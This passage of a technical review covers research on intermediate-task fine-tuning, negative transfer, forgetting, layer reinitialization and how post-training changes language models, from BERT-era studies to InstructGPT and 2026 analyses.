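| HellaSwag | Choose the right continuation of a scene | +2.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer common-sense questions | +1.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| MNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | +0.7 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| SciTail | The same, with school science | +0.2 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
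| SST-2 | Classify film reviews | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| QA-SRL | Answer questions about the verbs in a sentence | −1.3 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| QAMR | Answer questions about all the words in a sentence | −1.8 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| QQP | Detect questions with the same meaning | −7.1 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| SocialIQA | Answer questions about social situations | −7.9 | −4.1 | −1.3 |
| CCG | Tag each word with its grammatical role | −9.9 | −3.6 | −1.0 |

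SocialIQA and CCG lowered scores on all ten targets, and QQP lowered them on eight. This is negative transfer, where training on one task makes a model worse at another. The amount of intermediate data had no consistent effect. QQP and MNLI are both very large, but only QQP did serious harm. The kind of task didn't reliably predict the effect either. Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that tasks requiring complex reasoning usually work best, but SocialIQA, which also tests common sense with multiple-choice questions, was a surprising exception.

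Failed runs make these averages hard to interpret. If two runs score 84 and the third gets stuck at 54, the average is 74, which looks like a 10-point loss from a baseline of 84 even though two of the three models lost nothing. The STILTs experiments mostly avoided this problem by reporting the best of 20 runs on small datasets. Pruksachatkun and colleagues averaged three runs and deliberately included the failures.

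These failures could distort the results in either direction. After training on QQP, the score for labeling parts of speech fell by 97.4 points from a baseline of 98.1. The model still did well on other probes that depend on grammar, so the drop more likely came from fine-tuning failing on that probe in all three runs than from forgetting. On some very small probing datasets, the baseline runs failed instead, so almost any intermediate task appeared to help.

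### Signs of forgetting

Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspected that the harmful tasks were making RoBERTa forget its pretraining. RoBERTa learned by predicting masked words, and the probes most like that task test whether the model can detect an altered sentence. Across intermediate tasks and repeated runs, scores on these probes correlated strongly with scores on the targets. The averages in the table show the same pattern. The rank correlation between changes on the targets and changes on the replaced-word probe, calculated from the 11 rows, is 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

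For both probes in the table, the correlation came almost entirely from the harmful tasks. The three most helpful tasks barely changed the probe scores, which should have risen along with the target scores if intermediate training worked by improving the model's general grasp of language. The results fit better with the idea that helpful tasks teach the model something useful without erasing much, while harmful tasks erase what the model needs for the target tasks.

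The evidence for forgetting is still indirect. Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested how well the models learned related tasks afterwards, not how well they could still predict masked words. A model that had kept its knowledge but become hard to fine-tune would also do badly on both the probing and target tasks. The researchers therefore presented forgetting as a conjecture.

As remedies, they suggested mixing the pretraining task into the intermediate training and limiting how far the weights move. Both later had counterparts in RLHF. PPO-ptx mixes in pretraining data, and the KL penalty limits changes to the model's outputs rather than its weights.

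Within months, largely the same group tested the first remedy in *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too* (Phang, Calixto and colleagues, 2020), using XLM-R, a version of RoBERTa pretrained on 100 languages. They trained it on English intermediate tasks, fine-tuned it on English data for the target task where available, and tested it in up to 40 languages. They worried that so much English would make the model forget the other languages. The setup resembles InstructGPT's, where training on mostly English prompts lowered scores on French translation.

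To prevent such forgetting, they continued masked-word training on two million Wikipedia sentences in 40 languages during the intermediate stage. With QQP as the intermediate task, the average change across nine target tasks improved from −1.5 to +5.0. About three quarters of that improvement came from one target, recognizing names, where two of the three runs without this training had gone very badly. The training also reduced QQP's harm on most of the other targets.

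For seven of the nine intermediate tasks, however, rehearsal lowered the average. HellaSwag's gain fell from 7.0 points to 3.1, mostly because the model got worse at matching sentences with their translations. Phang, Calixto and colleagues concluded that rehearsal brought no overall benefit. A reader in 2021 could have learned from this study that rehearsal pulls a model back towards its old behavior, whether or not that behavior was better. PPO-ptx likewise lost some of RLHF's gains.

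The fear about languages proved mostly unfounded. After training on MNLI without the remedy, XLM-R lost 1.2 points on inference in 15 languages and 0.7 on tagging words in 33. These results did not predict that InstructGPT would lose more than a third of its translation score when OpenAI fine-tuned it without pretraining data. But XLM-R, unlike InstructGPT, got further training on most target tasks before each test, which could hide or repair some damage.

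### What an intermediate task teaches

Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, soon challenged the idea that reasoning tasks help because they teach reasoning. They trained RoBERTa-large on HellaSwag, whose wrong continuations are machine-written, so a model can find the right answer partly by spotting the one a person wrote. When they removed the opening of each scene from the test questions, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 65.0%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

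Chang and Lu then built two intermediate tasks that required little beyond telling real text from fake. One was HellaSwag without the openings, and the other used sentences from Wikipedia, with false endings written by GPT-2. Both helped about as much as HellaSwag, even on target tasks about medicine and social situations. Training on just 2,000 examples of the first task brought noticeable gains. Chang and Lu suggest that the intermediate stage mainly bridges the gap between predicting masked words and classifying whole passages, though they leave a full explanation to later work.

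Part of the benefit was again fewer failed runs. With CoLA as the intermediate task and a test of word meanings as the target, the average result over 36 training settings rose by 3.9 points, but the best result fell by 0.3. Someone who tried all 36 settings and kept the best result would have done slightly better without the intermediate stage.

Results also varied between models. In *Does QA-based intermediate training help fine-tuning language models for text classification?*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) trained four models on SQuAD 2.0 and then fine-tuned them on 16 classification tasks. Only three of the tasks improved for all four models, and those three also involved answering questions. On CoLA, one small model's score fell from 44.5 to 35.4, while another's rose slightly. Similarity between the tasks seems to have mattered more than how much reasoning they required.

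These findings limit what we can conclude about instruction tuning from the earlier averages. A model that is easier to fine-tune is useful if fine-tuning comes next, but people give a finished assistant new tasks just by prompting it, so they don't get that benefit.

### From one task to fifty

Choosing an intermediate task was largely trial and error. In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid the choice by using almost everything available. They added a stage called pre-finetuning, in which they trained RoBERTa and the text generator BART on about 50 datasets with 4.8 million labeled examples in total. They then fine-tuned the models on individual target tasks, as before.

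Mixing so many tasks made training unstable at first, because the losses had very different sizes. A model that guesses evenly among n options has a loss of log n. This is 0.69 for a yes-or-no question and about 10.8 when the model picks the next word of a summary from a vocabulary of 50,000. The team's solution was to divide each loss:

scaled loss = loss / log(number of options)

Every task's loss then starts at about 1, so summarization no longer outweighs classification. They also combined examples from many tasks in each update, which worked much better than training on one dataset after another. Research on forgetting would suggest this result, since an update that includes the old tasks is less likely to erase them.

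To see how many tasks were needed, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained seven copies of RoBERTa-base on mixtures of different sizes, the smallest with 10 datasets, then fine-tuned each copy on five targets. On four of the five, training on small mixtures led to worse final scores than using no mixture at all. Beyond a turning point, usually around 15 datasets but ranging from 10 to 25 depending on the target, scores rose roughly in line with the number of datasets. Scores on the fifth target, RTE, improved from the start.

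Aghajanyan and colleagues concluded that earlier failures came from using too few tasks. The experiment only partly supports this. It included no mixtures of fewer than 10 datasets, and each larger mixture contained all the smaller ones, so the turning point may depend on which datasets came first. Even with the full mixture, BART's score on HellaSwag fell from 84.1 to 75.9, although HellaSwag was in the mixture and RoBERTa-large improved on it.

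In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) used up to 107 tasks and tested directly whether results from small combinations predict the effect of a large mixture. They started with T5, a Google model that handles every task by turning one text into another. They sorted tasks into eight families, such as summarization and common-sense questions, and fine-tuned T5 on each pair of families.

Negative transfer was common. In 21 of 56 cases, a task family did worse when trained with another family than when trained alone on the same amount of its own data. Summarization did the most damage. The model scored 7.8 on answering factual questions from memory when it was also trained on summarization, compared with 14.7 when it was trained only on such questions.

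The researchers then picked the four families that had helped the others most, 48 tasks in total, and mixed these into T5's pretraining. For comparison, they tried random sets of 55 tasks and the full set. They fine-tuned each model on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

| Tasks mixed into pretraining | Number of tasks | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.1 |
| Chosen from the pairwise results | 48 | 76.4 |
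| Chosen at random | 55 | 77.0 |
| All | 107 | 79.9 |

The carefully chosen set of tasks did only slightly better than no tasks, and slightly worse than a random set of about the same size. Adding tasks helped much more than selecting them, even though the full set included summarization. Some of the gain may simply have come from overlap with the test, because the 107 tasks include SuperGLUE's own and a larger mixture was more likely to contain SuperGLUE training data.

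### FLAN and T0

In Muppet and ExT5, training on the mixture prepared the model for fine-tuning on a target task, a step that FLAN and T0 dropped. For FLAN, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021) trained a 137-billion-parameter Google model on 62 datasets, with ten instruction templates for each. They grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by task type. To test the model on a cluster, they left that cluster out of training, then gave the model its tasks with instructions alone.

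FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. In a separate test with three task clusters held out, the average score rose as Wei and colleagues added training clusters, and had not leveled off after seven. Only the sentiment cluster contributed little. When the team trained on the same examples without instructions, or with only the dataset's name, scores on new tasks were much lower.

T0, a much smaller model, gave similar results. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained this 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on prompts written by 36 volunteers. It matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not been trained on. Training on more prompts per dataset also made the model less sensitive to the wording of requests.

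FLAN did less well on tasks close to pretraining. On seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution, most of which ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, it beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues explain that instructions add nothing when the task is to continue a text. Similarly, the harm from intermediate training in the RoBERTa study showed up on the probes most like pretraining. Both results suggest monitoring the skills the base model already has, since new training can damage them and has little room to improve them.

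### Whether the one-task results were misleading

A task that does harm on its own can be harmless in a large mixture, probably because no single task then determines where the weights end up. In the RoBERTa study, three of the 11 intermediate tasks lowered scores by seven points or more, three others caused smaller losses, and nobody could say in advance which would help. In 2020, those results alone might have suggested that instruction tuning would fail, since training on dozens of tasks at once could combine the damage. But Muppet's successful mixture included QQP and ExT5's included SocialIQA, both of which had done harm in the RoBERTa study.

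Extending the results too far would have been a mistake. Pruksachatkun and colleagues had deliberately studied one task at a time to isolate what each one taught. Early trials of mixtures were also inconclusive. In the STILTs experiments, GPT scored 70.4 on RTE when trained on MNLI first, but 68.6 when trained on both tasks together. In the study of 40 languages, a mixture of all nine intermediate tasks gained 8.7 points, only slightly more than the 8.2 gained from the best single task. Muppet corrected the impression in January 2021, more than a year before the InstructGPT paper, so a careful reader of the whole literature would not have been misled for long.

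The one-task research correctly identified forgetting as a likely side effect of supervised training, and it included two remedies that developers of assistants later used in some form. But its results were misleading about the effect of training on many supervised tasks. The number of tasks does not fully explain the difference, because FLAN's mixture helped only the larger models.

### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

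By early 2022, there were two ways to train an instruction-following model, either on public datasets rewritten as instructions or with human feedback on real requests. To compare them, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from an extended version of T0's data. They kept the version of each model that their reward model scored highest, to make the comparison fair.

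On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (both ±4 points). The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3, but no better than GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. They also lost about 70% of their comparisons with a GPT-3 model fine-tuned only on contractors' example answers to about 13,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of the number in the FLAN or T0 data.

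Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that a computer can score, mainly classification and question answering, but these tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Second, they argued that such datasets rarely contain the variety of requests real users make.

The comparison favors InstructGPT because the prompts came from customers already using earlier InstructGPT models, and it had trained on requests from the same source. However, contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the result doesn't just reflect the tastes of the people who trained it.

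The result exposes a problem with the older research's practice of choosing tasks by benchmark. Researchers considered an intermediate task good if it raised scores on sets like GLUE and SuperGLUE, and ExT5 chose its tasks in much the same way. FLAN did very well by that standard, but training GPT-3 on the same data made it only modestly better at what customers wanted. InstructGPT satisfied customers but scored lower on reading comprehension. In both cases, training improved performance on the kind of work it covered but did little to protect performance on the rest. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both types of data.

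### Mid-training

The intermediate stage continues today as mid-training, which comes between pretraining and post-training. The model trains on a smaller, more carefully chosen data mixture, often rich in mathematics, code and worked answers. It usually still predicts the next word, so it needs no new classifier, and developers can keep ordinary web text in the mixture as a form of rehearsal.

T0 had a similar stage. T5 was pretrained to fill in missing pieces of text, which is a poor match for answering prompts. Sanh and colleagues therefore built T0 from a version of T5 that other researchers had trained on a further 100 billion tokens of ordinary next-word prediction, about a tenth as many as in the original pretraining. The text came from the same collection of web pages, so the purpose was to change how the model worked with text rather than to teach it new facts. This stage fits well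 with Chang and Lu's explanation of intermediate tasks as a bridge between two kinds of training.

ExT5 offers a rare direct comparison of when to introduce labeled tasks. The model scored 79.9 on SuperGLUE when all 107 tasks were mixed into pretraining, but 78.1 when they came in a separate stage afterwards, despite more training in total. Aribandi and colleagues suggest that the separate stage may have caused the model to forget some of its pretraining, or that early mixing brought pretraining closer to the final task. They also found that training on labeled tasks without any web text gave much worse results. These findings favor gradual changes of data over abrupt ones, but the model was a small version of T5 and was fine-tuned before testing, so they can't show how much a modern assistant would forget.

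## Layer reinitialization and where fine-tuning acts

Failed runs made many of the results on intermediate tasks less clear. In 2020, several teams investigated why BERT failed so often on small datasets. One of the remedies they found was layer reinitialization, which replaces the learned weights of some layers with random ones before fine-tuning. This often improved the results, even though it deliberately erased part of what BERT had learned.

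### Discarding BERT's top layers

BERT-large is a stack of 24 layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for every word in the text, revises it and passes it to the next layer. During pretraining, an output layer turns the final vectors into guesses about masked words. Fine-tuning replaces that output layer with a new classifier but normally keeps all 24 layers.

In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) doubted that all 24 pretrained layers were worth keeping. Research on image recognition had found that lower layers learn general features, while upper layers specialize in the pretraining task. If BERT's top layers were useful mainly for predicting masked words, replacing their weights with random ones might give a classifier a better starting point.

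They reset the top one to six layers, along with a small layer that summarizes the text for the classifier. They drew the new weights from the same distribution used to initialize BERT before pretraining, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02, then fine-tuned the whole model as usual. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose how many layers to reset, and they averaged test scores over 20 runs with different random seeds. QNLI, in the table, is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

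| Dataset | Standard, 3 passes | Layers reset, 3 passes | Standard, longer | Layers reset, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| CoLA | 63.0 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| QNLI, 1,000 examples | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| QQP, 1,000 examples | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |

After three passes through the data, the models with reset layers did better on every dataset, and by 14 points on MNLI. But three passes through 1,000 examples amount to only 96 weight updates. With up to 3,200 updates, the gap shrank to 0.8 points on RTE and 1.3 on MNLI, and it reversed on CoLA. The pretrained top layers mostly slowed learning at the start of training.

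Resetting more layers eventually made scores level off or fall, presumably because it began to destroy features that most tasks need. The point at which this happened varied between datasets.

Zhang and colleagues also traced many failed runs to a detail of the software. The usual version of Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, left out a correction that makes early steps smaller:

corrected step size = step size × √(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

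Here t is the update number. The correction cuts the step to 15% of its size at update 10 and to 30% at update 96, so a short run without it takes steps more than three times too large throughout. On RTE, 48% of runs without the correction scored below 55%, close to random guessing.

All the figures in the table include the correction. With the correction, penalizing distance from the pretrained weights made no noticeable difference (69.6 on RTE, compared with 69.5), and mixout helped inconsistently. Intermediate training on MNLI still raised the RTE score to 81.8. The missing correction probably caused many of the failed runs that mixout had prevented in 2019.

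### Which layers carry the transfer

In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) measured how much each layer contributes by resetting layers. They kept the first few pretrained layers of the 12-layer BERT-base, randomized the rest, fine-tuned the whole model and compared the scores. The tasks were QNLI, CoLA and film review classification, with between 500 and 50,000 training examples.

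With plenty of data, the early layers generally provided most of the benefit, perhaps because the model could learn substitutes for the later ones. The middle and later layers mattered more when data was scarce. The pattern also varied by task. At 5,000 examples, almost all the benefit for QNLI came from the first four layers, while performance on the film reviews fell most when the middle layers were reinitialized, and CoLA benefited from layers throughout the network.

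Zhang and colleagues reset at most a quarter of BERT-large's layers and picked the best number for each dataset, whereas Tamkin and colleagues tried every number up to all 12 of BERT-base's layers. This difference may explain why resets helped BERT-large most on tiny datasets, even though that is where BERT-base relied most on its later layers.

In another test, they kept all the pretrained weights but shuffled the order of the layers. After fine-tuning, the shuffled networks scored, on average, not much better than a network with random weights. A layer's usefulness depends mainly on what the layers around it do, so it is risky to treat one part of a network as the place where a skill is stored.

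### Which layers fine-tuning changes

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing (identifying which words in a sentence depend on which others). For each layer, they calculated how similar the vectors were for every pair of words in a 5,000-word sample, then correlated these similarities between the two models. A correlation of 1 means the layer still arranges words in the same way.

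Most of the change was near the top. After MNLI training, the correlation on Wikipedia text was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7, while the parsing model diverged from layer 4 or 5. Freezing experiments gave similar results. Accuracy on MNLI barely dropped as long as the last two layers could change, but SQuAD needed at least four.

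Fine-tuning appeared to cause little forgetting. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to read grammar and meaning from the models' vectors, a method called probing. Across eight probes, fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD lowered scores by at most 2.9 points, while a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than the original. Fine-tuning also changed the vectors for Wikipedia sentences much less than those for text like the training data. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) likewise found that fine-tuning largely preserved the original arrangement of the data.

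A reader in 2021 could have concluded that training an assistant would adjust the top of the network and leave unrelated skills alone. InstructGPT's losses on translation and reading comprehension were much larger than that. One reason may be that a probe only shows that information is present in the vectors. Merchant and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuned models often ignore grammar when they make predictions, even though a probe can still find it. (Whether such unused skills can be recovered is a separate question.)

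### Forgetting in failed runs

Researchers often blamed BERT's failed fine-tuning runs on catastrophic forgetting. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, tested this with three failed and three successful runs of BERT-large on RTE. They measured how well each model could still predict masked words in Wikipedia articles, then restored the pretrained weights layer by layer, from the top down, and measured again.

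The failed models had become much worse at predicting masked words. Restoring around 10 of the top layers, out of 24 in total, was often enough to recover this ability, so the damage was in the upper part of the network. The successful models showed the same pattern but lost much less of the ability.

The failed models had not learned RTE either. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss from giving two labels equal probability. The models had therefore forgotten without learning anything new, whereas the usual account of catastrophic forgetting is that learning a new task displaces the old one. The gradients had almost vanished in the lower layers and were sizable only near the top. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that failed optimization had caused the forgetting. Fine-tuning became much more stable with the Adam correction, or with longer training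 at a lower learning rate.

They also wrote that there was "no clear motivation" for preserving masked-word prediction after fine-tuning. This was reasonable for BERT, because a copy trained on RTE only has to answer RTE questions, and its users have already removed the output layer that predicts masked words.

An assistant still uses its pretraining skill for every word it writes. How well it predicts ordinary text is also a rough check on many other abilities, because that text includes translations, facts and code. A model that gets worse at predicting it has probably lost something a user will eventually want. The pretraining term in OpenAI's PPO-ptx rewarded text prediction, the skill that the BERT researchers saw no reason to keep.

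A footnote in the same paper mentions one possible exception, fine-tuning as an intermediate step, and leaves it to future work. That case is closer to post-training, where a model has to remain useful for later tasks. The older research measured the loss correctly but missed its importance for general-purpose models.

### Why the reset need not work on an assistant

BERT's top layers were expendable because the pretraining task they had served was no longer needed. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, by contrast, normally keep the base model's output layer, which holds a vector for each word in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next word by taking the dot product of that word's vector and the final vector for the text, and higher scores become higher probabilities.

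Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "Paris" with the vector (2, 0) and "banana" with (0, 2). After "The capital of France is", the trained layers produce (2, 0). "Paris" scores 4 and "banana" scores 0, which gives "Paris" a probability of 98%. If random top layers produce (0.1, 0.3) instead, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 40%. The word vectors have not changed, but they no longer match what the layers below produce.

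A new BERT classifier has no such match to lose, because it starts with random weights. An assistant with reset top layers would have to relearn how to write from its post-training data, which is tiny compared with its pretraining text.

Post-training changes the output layer more in some models than in others. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), the layer is almost identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it changed substantially, and some patterns that had grouped brackets and punctuation came to group Turkish, Korean and English words. Both models still use the layer to predict the next word.

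InstructGPT's reward model is more like BERT. Ouyang and colleagues removed its next-word output and trained it to produce a single score, so resetting a few top layers might harm it less.

### Where post-training changes large models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly seven billion parameters. In these large models, the weights also changed more towards the upper layers. But the size of the change correlated most strongly with the gain in accuracy about 60% of the way up, which suggests that the most useful changes are in the middle.

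Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar split in models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They compared each layer's vectors before and after supervised fine-tuning, using an index that equals 1 when the vectors' arrangement is the same. In the largest model, the index stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. Vectors near the top would differ most even if every layer changed equally, because each layer passes its changes upwards. This accumulation can't explain the result of Harada and colleagues, who measured the weights directly.

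Zhao and colleagues then used LoRA on selected layers only. On grade-school math problems, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with LoRA in the middle layers and 28% with LoRA in all of them. Training only the top or bottom fifth of the layers made performance worse, but for BERT on MNLI, changing just the last two layers had been nearly enough. The 2020 research therefore correctly predicted where post-training would make the largest changes, but did not reliably predict which changes would matter.

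Zhao and colleagues argue that forgetting happens mainly in the top layers, where new information overwrites old features. This agrees with the masked-word experiment but is harder to reconcile with the averaging experiments of Lin and colleagues, where moving only the lowest layers partway back to their pre-RLHF weights raised both benchmark scores and reward. If all the forgetting were in the top layers, partly restoring the lowest ones should have done little for the benchmarks.

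Measurements can also miss part of the change. Zhao and colleagues tracked only the weights of the attention modules, which move information between words. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that post-training made substantially larger changes to the other main part of each layer, the MLP, in Llama models of three sizes. (An MLP processes each word's vector separately.)

Where fine-tuning acts also depends on the behavior. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the separate units within an attention module, that affect whether Llama-3.1-8B agrees with a user's opinion. After instruction tuning, the average effect of the ten strongest early heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116, while that of the ten strongest late heads barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.118.

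*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studied how models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. In three model families, instruction tuning mostly kept the same late-layer heads and changed how strongly they acted. The tuned models were much more likely to reject a short false statement in the prompt. In both studies, much of the mechanism behind the behavior already existed in the base model.

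### Six alignment methods compared

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026), Sinha, Garg and colleagues compared six preference methods (PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO) on three models with three or four billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

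| Training | Layer with the best probe | Probe accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11 | 84.4% | 6.33 |
| PPO | 11 | 84.7% | 6.23 |
| SimPO | 11 | 84.6% | 6.62 |
| DPO | 13 | 80.3% | 6.45 |
| GRPO | 13 | 94.6% | 6.36 |
| KTO | 24 | 95.8% | 6.31 |
| ORPO | 25 | 78.6% | 2.12 |

Across the three models, the best layer for probing varied between 11 and 25, depending on the model and the method. The preference is easiest to read at that layer, but training may have changed the model more at another layer.

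Comparing probe accuracy with MT-Bench scores shows that a probe can reveal little about behavior. KTO raised probe accuracy by 11 points without improving the answers, and DPO lowered it while the answers got slightly better. ORPO ruined the model, but probe accuracy fell by only 6 points. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, so the damage may not have come from the method itself. The small drops in probe accuracy that Merchant and colleagues found in BERT are therefore weak evidence that its skills were intact.

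Sinha and colleagues describe their work as diagnostic because they did not switch off or swap components to see which ones mattered. Their starting models were also already instruction-tuned, and the researchers trained only the attention modules, using LoRA. The study can't show where the first step from base model to assistant takes place.

### The first words of an answer

Post-training can also change some parts of an answer more than others. Researchers working on BERT classifiers had no reason to consider this, because a classifier outputs a single label. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in the answers, they gave the base model the prompt and the preceding tokens, then checked how it ranked the chat model's token.

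The base model's first choice matched the fine-tuned model's at 77.7% of positions, and the fine-tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic or cautious words, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Differences were largest at the beginning of the answer and shrank as it went on.

These figures make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model predicts each word from the chat model's preceding text. If it wrote the whole response itself, it might diverge at the first word and never return to a similar answer. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues also used the kind of prompts that assistants train on, so their results provide little evidence about skills outside that range.

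Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same concentration in safety training. On harmful answers to harmful requests, the KL divergence between aligned and base models was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal.

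They attribute the shallowness to what the training data covers. In supervised fine-tuning, people write responses that refuse from the start, and hardly anyone writes half of a harmful answer and then declines. In RLHF, the reward applies to answers the model writes itself. Once these almost always open with a refusal, the model rarely produces the later part of a harmful answer, so the reward has little effect on that part.

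Post-training can avoid shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training examples in a planned order. The ordered version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, may also show a different pattern. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) found that their differences from an ordinary instruction-tuned model tend to recur at the start of each sentence, but the two models in its main example also differ greatly in size. The training method matters too. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), GRPO shifted a model's choice of tokens much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

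If post-training mainly changes how answers begin, scores should fall most on tests with very short answers, because the first few words are the whole answer. The losses of InstructGPT's PPO model fit this prediction only in part. DROP, where many answers are a single number, was among the worst affected tests, but so was translation from French, which requires whole sentences. A bad opening could still spoil a translation, for example if the model comments on the French sentence instead of translating it, but a change confined to the first few words would not explain errors throughout the translation.

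## Whether lost skills are erased or only hidden

When a model stops giving right answers, training may have erased a skill from its weights, or the model may still have the skill but no longer use it. The benchmark score is the same either way. The difference matters in practice for the alignment tax because a better prompt or a little training may bring back a hidden skill, while the model must relearn an erased one.

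### Savings in relearning

The oldest way to tell whether a lost skill has been erased or only hidden is the relearning test, which Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from Ebbinghaus. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) describes the simplest version, in which a network masters one task, then a second, then the first again.

savings ratio = training steps needed the first time / training steps needed the second time

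If the network took 1,000 steps to learn the first task and 250 to relearn it later, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would suggest that nothing useful was left. A higher ratio means the weights still held something that helped, even if the network had scored zero on the task before relearning it.

Accuracy and relearning speed can lead to quite different conclusions about forgetting. Ashley and colleagues trained small networks to recognize two kinds of clothing and then two others, using four training algorithms. Afterwards, accuracy on the first two kinds was below 0.1% with every algorithm, which looks like total forgetting. But the networks still differed in how much faster they relearned the task than they had first learned it, and the simplest algorithm produced the largest gain in speed.

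Faster relearning doesn't prove that a network kept the original skill, because practice on one task can make related tasks easier. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network needed less retraining each time it returned to a forgotten task, but from the third task on, new tasks also became easier to learn.

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) controlled for this with 576 invented facts and a small Qwen model. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the right answer, one saw the same names and answers but never the fact itself, and one learned a wrong answer. All copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts before relearning the old ones. During the first 16 updates, the odds of the right answer rose about 19% more, on average, in copies that had learned it before than in copies that had not. Learning a wrong answer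 gave no advantage, so the benefit came from learning the fact itself.

Restoring a fact took only about 18% fewer updates than teaching a new one, and the copies had only partly forgotten the facts when Zhou tested them. A harsher procedure caused nearly complete forgetting but also ruined the model.

### Facts inside a fine-tuned BERT

Researchers can also look for lost knowledge without retraining the model. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) tested BERT models on statements with a missing word, such as "The capital of Germany is ___". BERT's output layer reads only the last of its 12 layers, and fine-tuning may change that last layer so much that the output layer no longer matches it. Wallat et al. therefore froze each model and used Wikipedia text to train a new output layer for each of its 12 layers.

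An earlier layer of a model can give the right answer even when the last layer does not. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", layer 10 of the original BERT gives the right answer, Philadelphia, but the last layer ranks it only 26th. Wallat and colleagues therefore counted a fact as forgotten only if some layer of the original BERT had ranked the right word first and no layer of the fine-tuned model did.

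The table shows averages over four sets of statements. Facts gained are those that only the fine-tuned model got right, as a share of those BERT got right. The last column measures how badly each model predicts masked words in Wikipedia text, so lower is better. For this test, the question-answering and ranking models got a new output layer, while the other three already had one trained to predict masked words.

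| Fine-tuning task | Facts forgotten | Facts gained | Loss on masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | – | – | 2.12 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD 1.1) | 55.0% | 15.8% | 2.93 |
| Answering questions, some unanswerable (SQuAD 2) | 53.3% | 18.8% | 2.78 |
| Ranking search results (MS MARCO) | 34.8% | 16.5% | 2.06 |
| Predicting masked words (MS MARCO text) | 42.3% | 31.3% | 1.93 |
| Predicting masked words (SQuAD text) | 23.8% | 21.8% | 1.76 |

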